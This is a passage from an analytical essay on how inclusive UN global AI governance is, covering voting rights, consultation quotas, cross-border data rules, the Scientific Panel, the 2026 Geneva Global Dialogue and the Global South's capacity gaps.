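Fournier-Tombs and colleagues reserve votes for governments because governments are accountable to their citizens and companies are not. This is a good reason to deny a vote to a software company that would have to follow the standard, but a less convincing reason to deny one to a women's group. Many of the governments that would vote are also not meaningfully accountable to their citizens. But nobody elected the women's group either, and it would be hard to decide which of several rival groups should vote on behalf of Filipino women. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues write that civil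 society should take part in decisions affecting the rights of those it represents, but they do not explain how far a role without a vote would satisfy this.

Much would also depend on who controls the list of invited organizations. A UN committee of 19 states already screens non-governmental organizations for consultative status. Its members kept the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination, waiting for about 15 years. The authors don't say who would draw up the list for AI or whether a rejected group could appeal.

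### Quotas for consultations

The note recommends regular consultations with companies and civil society, with participants rotating as often as every quarter. Quotas for these consultations would ensure diversity by location, age, race, gender, sexual orientation, ethnic origin, socioeconomic status and disability. The note would not require governments to send women to the assembly or the council.

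The note does not set percentages, and the design of the quotas would matter. If half of the 20 people in a consultation had to be women and half had to come from the Global South, ten women from Europe and ten men from Africa would meet both quotas without including a single African woman. Organizers could set quotas for combinations instead, but eight characteristics with only two categories each produce 256 combinations. Some of the characteristics are also dangerous to ask about. For example, a gay man from a country that criminalizes homosexuality may not want his sexual orientation on a UN form.

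Ndior proposes that organizers announce they are drafting rules, let anyone respond, and separately consult the communities that AI affects most. Open comment avoids arguments over who represents whom, but it favours people who have the time, hear about the process and can write in a suitable language. Quotas and open comment could reasonably be combined, since each covers part of what the other misses.

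### Who controls the data?

Global rules would have to cover how data moves between countries. In *Regulating Cross-Border Data Flows*, published in October 2023, Fournier-Tombs, UNU rector Tshilidzi Marwala and Serge Stinckwich, head of research at UNU's Macau institute, argue that data should move more easily across borders, with safeguards (Marwala, Fournier-Tombs and Stinckwich, 2023). They reason that AI needs diverse data to be less biased, and that a patchwork of national restrictions keeps data apart and makes companies duplicate work. They also describe a divide between data-rich and data-poor countries, and expect freer flows to help the Global South get more from AI in fields such as health and climate.

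The main obstacle they discuss is data localization, the requirement that organizations store or process data in the country where they collected it. Russia requires this for its citizens' personal data. The brief also lists India as considering a localization bill, but India had withdrawn that bill in August 2022 and a year later passed a data protection law without a general localization requirement. The EU lets personal data leave if it will have equivalent protection abroad. Japan has promoted "Data Free Flow with Trust" since 2019, and China published draft rules to relax its controls on data exports weeks before the brief came out.

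The brief's ten recommendations include common data protection standards, strong encryption, and help for developing countries to build infrastructure. The third is to "promote data localization", which is odd because the brief repeatedly warns against it. The longer explanation is milder, saying that localization can address privacy and security concerns but too much of it can hold back growth, so governments should strike a balance. The brief does not specify where the balance lies or which kinds of data should stay in the country.

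This is a dilemma for a country such as Senegal. Suppose a hospital in Dakar has thousands of chest scans. If the scans can leave the country, a foreign company may use them to build a diagnostic tool that works better for Senegalese patients, but the company will own the tool and can charge Senegal for it. If the scans have to stay, Senegal can bargain over access, but its own researchers may not have the computers to use them. In the terms of Fournier-Tombs's public health paper, free data flows make adaptation easier, while local control helps with creation only where there is local capacity. The recommendation on infrastructure may therefore help data-poor countries more than any rule about moving data across borders. Marwala and colleagues do not propose a way for a country that supplies data to share in the profits.

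Common standards raise the question of who writes them. The authors describe the EU's data protection law as a global benchmark, but harmonizing around it would again have countries adopt rules written elsewhere. They separately recommend mutual recognition, under which countries accept each other's rules even when their methods differ. This would leave more room for local choices but would be harder to agree on, because a country with strict rules has to trust one with looser rules.

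### Is a new agency needed?

UN Secretary-General António Guterres had already welcomed calls for a new UN entity inspired by the IAEA, ICAO or the IPCC, the three bodies that the technical note analyzes, in a speech excerpted on CAIDP's *United Nations and Artificial Intelligence* page. Ryan Nabil, director of technology policy at the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, thinks a single global agency would be a mistake.

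In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Nabil first argues against comparing AI with nuclear power. AI depends more on data and algorithms, which are easier to obtain than the reactors, fissile material and often secret knowledge that nuclear energy requires. Private companies also do much of the work on AI, whereas a handful of states dominate nuclear energy. An inspectorate like the IAEA would therefore suit AI badly. He adds that governments broadly agree on the danger of nuclear proliferation but not on the long-term risks of AI, and that autonomous weapons, surveillance and unequal development are separate problems for separate institutions.

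He cites a UN resolution on autonomous weapons from autumn 2023 as evidence of disagreement. Five countries, including India and Russia, voted against it, and eight, including China, abstained. But 164 countries voted for it in committee, so the example supports the narrower conclusion that the UN can find large majorities on AI, though these may not include some of the states whose cooperation matters most.

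He would instead have existing UN agencies handle AI in their own fields. They would develop voluntary frameworks, advise developing countries that lack regulatory expertise, and do more on technical standards through the ITU. He does not object to inclusion and considers the UN's near-universal membership its main advantage over the OECD and similar bodies.

Some of this criticism does not apply to Fournier-Tombs and colleagues. They borrow little from the IAEA's inspections, include a mechanism for coordinating with other UN agencies, and state that a new body is not the only way forward. His point about consensus is harder to answer. UNESCO's members could all accept a recommendation on ethics partly because it did not bind them, and it would be much harder to persuade them to accept a binding convention based on the same text. Ndior sees a similar problem with enforcement, which he considers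 the surest way to regulate AI but also the most likely to deter states from taking part. He prefers regular reporting by governments and companies.

*AI Needs UN Oversight*, a Project Syndicate essay by the ethicist Peter Kirchschläger, goes much further than the technical note. It calls for a UN agency that would help decide which AI products may go on the market. Fournier-Tombs wanted a similar authorization process in 2021, but only for the UN's own systems.

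The choice of institution affects how much say excluded countries would get. The Multilateralism Board proposed a Global Commission on Just and Sustainable Digitalization, a forum for governments, companies and civil society that would cover data and the internet as well as AI. Fournier-Tombs and colleagues see advantages in that breadth, and Ndior likes the idea because a forum can start work without a founding treaty. A forum would be easier to create than the organization in the hiring example, but it need not have an assembly, an elected council or formal votes. The Philippines, like the women's group, could then end up able to speak but not to vote.

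## Have UN forums become more inclusive, and is a seat enough?

Since July 2026, every UN member state has been able to speak at a UN meeting devoted to governing AI. This is a gain for countries such as Senegal and the Philippines, but nobody votes on AI rules at the meeting, and many governments lack the experts to use the opportunity well. Women and marginalized groups have gained less than countries have.

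### The Advisory Body and the 118 countries

The Advisory Body, for which Fournier-Tombs coordinated research, did the preparatory work. In United Nations University's *Now Is Our Chance to Govern AI for Women's Empowerment*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, describes the body as gender-balanced and geographically diverse. Its co-chairs write in The Strategist's *Unlocking AI's potential for all through global collaboration* that they consulted more than 1,000 experts, reviewed 250 written submissions and held more than 100 virtual discussions. These figures are evidence of effort, but readers can't tell from them whose advice changed the final report.

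The best-known finding in that report is about AI governance outside the UN. The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI counted how many of seven prominent international initiatives each UN member state had joined. Draft slides on the website of UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, give the counting rule and the full results. A country counted as having joined if it had co-signed the relevant document, and membership of the European Union or the African Union was not enough by itself.

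| Initiatives joined | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of countries | 7 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 23 | 21 | 118 |

Computer Weekly's *UN body urges ‘globally inclusive and distributed’ AI governance* lists the seven countries that joined all seven initiatives, and they are the members of the G7. This was almost inevitable, because one of the initiatives was a G7 ministerial statement that no other country could sign.

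The 118 countries in the last column, most of them in the Global South, are more informative. Nine of them were among the top 60 AI nations, so a weak AI sector does not fully explain their absence. But the figure depends on which texts are counted. The Advisory Body left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, which would have reduced the 118 to almost zero. Leaving them out is reasonable in a count of non-UN efforts, but the figure does not show that 118 countries had no part in any international text on AI. The count may also overstate the involvement of the other 75 countries, since a government can sign a declaration without helping to write it.

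The Advisory Body's members made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a twice-yearly policy dialogue, an AI standards exchange, a capacity development network, a global fund, a data framework and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. They also considered a new international agency but did not recommend one at that stage.

### Fournier-Tombs's later interviews

Fournier-Tombs discussed the UN's role again in a podcast recorded as she left for her job with New York State. According to UNU-CPR, she covered how AI challenges the UN's existing processes, what role the UN can realistically play in governing AI, and how that role is changing as states, companies and civil society shape the agenda. UNU-CPR also credits her with contributing to early thinking about the Scientific Panel.

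An earlier interview, UN Geneva's *AI x Multilateralism*, is more relevant to whether countries have real influence. In it, Fournier-Tombs discussed the ethics of using AI in negotiations between states, including how diplomats already use it, the risks to state sovereignty, authenticity and agency, and "ethics by design", which means building safeguards into a system from the start.

These risks are probably greatest for small delegations. A ministry with two people working on AI has more reason to let a chatbot draft its statement than a ministry with fifty, and the chatbot will often come from an American or Chinese company. The country would still have its seat, but it would be less clear whether the delegate's statement reflected the country's own position.

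### How the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue came about

Member states took up two of the Advisory Body's ideas in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement from September 2024. They settled the details in General Assembly Resolution 79/325, which they adopted by consensus in August 2025.

The negotiations exposed a conflict between including governments and keeping science independent of them. Developing countries wanted governments to have a link to the Panel's administration and more say in nominating experts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. The Global North strongly opposed any channel for government influence. A stronger link would have given more say over the Panel to the United States and China as well as to Senegal.

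The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked for a recorded vote on the 40 experts the Secretary-General had nominated. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the Russian expert, citing ties to a state-owned bank. The UN's account of the meeting gives no reason for Paraguay's vote.

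The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Montreal AI institute that Panel co-chair Yoshua Bengio founded. They come from all five UN regional groups, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). The resolution calls for regional and gender balance and allows no more than two members of the same nationality. The other co-chair is Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Other women on the Panel include Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, Teresa Ludermir of Brazil and Alvitta Ottley of Saint Kitts and Nevis.

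However, nationality is an imperfect measure of regional balance. Dieng teaches at Princeton and Ottley at Washington University in St. Louis. They may well understand the needs of Senegal and Saint Kitts better than their American colleagues do, but their membership does not show that either country has the laboratories or research funding to produce such experts at home.

The Panel reviews existing evidence once a year. According to UNRIC's *UN AI panel begins work on global impact study*, it does not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Its members wrote their preliminary report in three months and published it on 1 July 2026, with a full report due in 2027. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the Panel's value depends on its independence, and that it has yet to show how it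 secures this.

### What the Geneva meeting produced

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Attendance counts differ widely. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 1,000 organizations. EJIL: Talk!'s legal analysis, *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) reports 2,200 from over 100 countries.

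If CADE's figure of 163 countries is right, the meeting drew most of the 118 countries that the Advisory Body had found were in none of the seven initiatives. Only 75 countries had joined any of them, so roughly 88 or more of the 118 must have sent a delegation.

The meeting produced no binding agreement. The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists them as the promise of AI for development; the persistent gaps in computing power, data and skills; the protection of human rights; and the need for cooperation. The first comes with the condition that countries build "capacity, not access alone".

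Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a more practical idea, a "Dialogue of Dialogues", in which the UN would link existing initiatives so that smaller coalitions could work on shared problems within an inclusive process. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, which could include shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible AI incident reports. A company in a poorer country might then be able to certify a product once instead of separately for each market.

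Governments were much less united on human rights. EJIL: Talk! points out that the statement by the Group of 77 and China did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. The EU, Australia and Uruguay, however, called for AI grounded in human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in February, so the bloc's joint statement does not reflect every member's views. The Dialogue's consultations showed a similar split, with governments ranking capacity-building first and nearly every other group ranking safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

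In practice, one of Fournier-Tombs's two demands can be met without the other. The Global South spoke through its governments, whose joint statement left out the rights that protect people from their own states. Women got some attention in the speeches. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, told the meeting that 96% of deepfakes reportedly target women and girls, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). But the co-chairs' four points single out children for protection and do not mention women.

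### What survived from the 2023 plan

The two UN bodies match the 2023 technical note by Fournier-Tombs and her co-authors in some respects, but governments kept the parts that required them to do the least.

| Proposal in the 2023 note | What exists in late 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessments about once a year | The Scientific Panel's annual report | Adopted |
| An assembly where every state votes | A Global Dialogue where every state can speak | Weakened |
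| Civil society groups as contributors, with diversity quotas for consultations | More than 1,000 organizations at the Dialogue | Partly adopted, without the quotas |
| Capacity development | Initiatives by UN agencies and a proposed global fund | Mostly unfunded |
| A binding convention | Nothing comparable from the UN | Missing |
| An elected council and a technical commission to write standards | Nothing comparable | Missing |
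| A possible route for complaints through the human rights system | Nothing specific to AI | Missing |

The Dialogue is also less secure than the permanent organization in the note. Participants at the Brookings discussion noted that its mandate covers only one more meeting, in New York in May 2027. The Panel, by comparison, has three years. Chatham House says a new Secretary-General could not abolish the Dialogue on their own but could give it less priority.

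Meanwhile, powerful states are making narrower arrangements. According to Reuters, the White House said on 3 December 2026 that six American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, would form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The companies had signed a voluntary accord with President Trump in September. Foreign governments are not part of the accord, although people around the world use these companies' products.

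Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office. The African Union has had a seat at the G20 since 2023. Even so, more than 100 countries are outside forums such as the G7 and G20, according to Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation (Cserep, *Mind the AI gap*, 2026). The Philippines is one of them, and Senegal takes part only through the African Union.

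The United States and China have also formed their own groups. Brookings lists 24 signatories for Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips and AI, and 29 for China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which has no Western members and few African ones. El Salvador co-chaired the UN Dialogue and joined Pax Silica within a two-week period. A small state may reasonably want a voice at the UN as well as the chips that the United States may offer.

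### Does a seat bring influence?

Png (2022), in *At the Tensions of South and North*, describes a "paradox of participation", in which an institution can invite more people from the Global South, even in proportion to their numbers, but leave structural harms unchanged because the same people still control the money, set the agenda and make the decisions. Png adds that institutions may use inclusion to improve their image, and cites research that found little evidence that participation improves the lives of the most vulnerable people in the long run.

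The Geneva meeting fits this description in part. According to the Global Network Initiative, civil society participants who met right afterwards asked for more transparency about how the organizers set the agenda, and for inclusion "beyond symbolic participation". But the lack of evidence that participation works doesn't show that it fails, and one two-day meeting is too little to judge by. Png also disputes that the Global South is powerless in international bodies, pointing out that its governments have blocked lopsided proposals and introduced norms of their own since decolonization. Those governments could not have done this without seats in those bodies.

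Lack of capacity is a more basic obstacle. Song Haitao, a Chinese member of the Panel, told the Geneva meeting that countries of the Global South generally lack the capacity to evaluate AI systems, audit their security and set standards (Wang and Chen, 2026, reporting for the Xinhua news agency). Song recommended open-source AI, because countries can adapt it to local needs, and praised China's own training programmes. Chinese companies release many of the leading open models, so his advice also serves China's interests, but the gap in capacity is real. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, report that only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. By their count, about 13 African countries, including Senegal, had an AI strategy or draft policy in July 2025.

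*Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest data on what governments do with their AI policies. Researchers in 135 countries and jurisdictions looked for public evidence of policies and their implementation between November 2023 and September 2025. Global South countries covered an average of 4.7 of the index's topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. But researchers found evidence of implementation in only 45% of the cases where these countries had an active framework, compared with 55% worldwide. In the Global South, 78% of the frameworks' coverage was non-binding, compared with 42% in the Global North.

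Only 36 of the 135 countries had a working mechanism for civil society to take part in AI governance. This matters to the women's group in Manila and anyone else who has to rely on a government to carry their views to the UN. In the other 99, a delegate who claims to speak for the public on AI may have no regular way of finding out what the public thinks.

The index is a limited test of influence because it measures national policy rather than success in international negotiations. It may also miss work by governments that publish little online. Its figures still support Fournier-Tombs's concern about capacity, because a country that struggles to carry out its own AI policy will probably struggle to monitor and shape a global one.

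### Could a smaller group do better?

Inclusion takes time. Almost two years passed between the Global Digital Compact and the first Dialogue, which ended with a summary, while the White House accord gave six companies about three months to appoint auditors. This difference in speed makes it tempting to leave urgent risks, such as AI systems that might soon help someone attack a power grid, to the few governments and companies that control those systems.

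In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) make a modest version of this case. They want the two countries to exchange technical advice on cybersecurity threats, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems, and to set aside disputes over issues such as export controls. The UN cannot easily substitute for such talks. Chatham House accepts that the Dialogue cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China, and participants at the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two countries cooperated on specific issues.

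Legitimacy is one reason not to stop there. Tony Oweke, who used to represent a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, argues in *Who Is Accountable When AI Goes Global?* that a few countries develop AI but many have to live with its effects, and that governments want clear rules to protect their agency and dignity. This moral argument may not persuade a government that cares only about stopping cyberattacks.

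Such a government has more reason to care about compliance. Anyone can download an open model and run it in a country that had no part in the rules, so an agreement between two governments would not cover many users. States that helped write a rule may be more willing to enforce it, as Ndior argued in 2023. But there is little direct evidence for this in AI, and judging by the implementation figures, many governments would probably struggle to enforce even rules they liked.

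Small groups may also overlook risks that mostly affect other people. Oweke's example is cancer-detection software that was trained on data from high-income countries and misdiagnoses patients in the Global South. Officials from Washington and Beijing could discuss cyberattacks for years without hearing about those patients, and they can't write rules against a harm they don't know about. This reply is the most convincing of the three because it doesn't depend on predicting how states will behave.

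Urgent technical talks can therefore run alongside a slower, inclusive forum, and the "Dialogue of Dialogues" would allow for this. The danger is that the small group holding the technical talks finishes first and its text becomes the global standard, much as the G20 took up the OECD's principles in 2019.

### What capacity development can fix

Fournier-Tombs, writing alone and with co-authors, has called for more investment in the Global South's own AI capacity. Her proposal answers the objection that a seat is useless without expertise. If Senegal had people who could audit a diagnostic tool, its delegate could bring test results to New York instead of a general appeal for fairness. The investment also helps with compliance, since regulators need many of the same skills to enforce a rule.

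Training is only a partial answer to Png, because skills do not give a country control over chips, models or the agenda. In a foreword to the 2026 index, the philanthropist Vilas Dhar points out that Peru has written one of the most comprehensive binding AI laws in the Global South. But he thinks such countries lack bargaining power, because they have to regulate technology that they depend on and cannot yet replace. They could gain some of that power by negotiating together or pooling their computers, but not through training courses alone.

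Capacity development also doesn't settle the argument about speed, because training a regulator takes years. It could widen the gap between governments and their citizens if all the money went to ministries. Adams and colleagues recommend also funding universities, labour groups and digital rights organizations, which would help the women's group in Manila more than funding ministries alone.

All of this depends on money that governments have been slow to offer. In February 2026 Guterres called for a $3 billion Global Fund for AI, an idea that came from the Advisory Body, according to the South Centre, a research organization of developing countries. Adams and colleagues cite an estimate that companies worldwide invested $581.7 billion in AI in 2025, so the fund would equal about half of one per cent of that amount. Five months after Guterres's call, civil society participants in Geneva still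 listed the Global South's financing gap among their main concerns.
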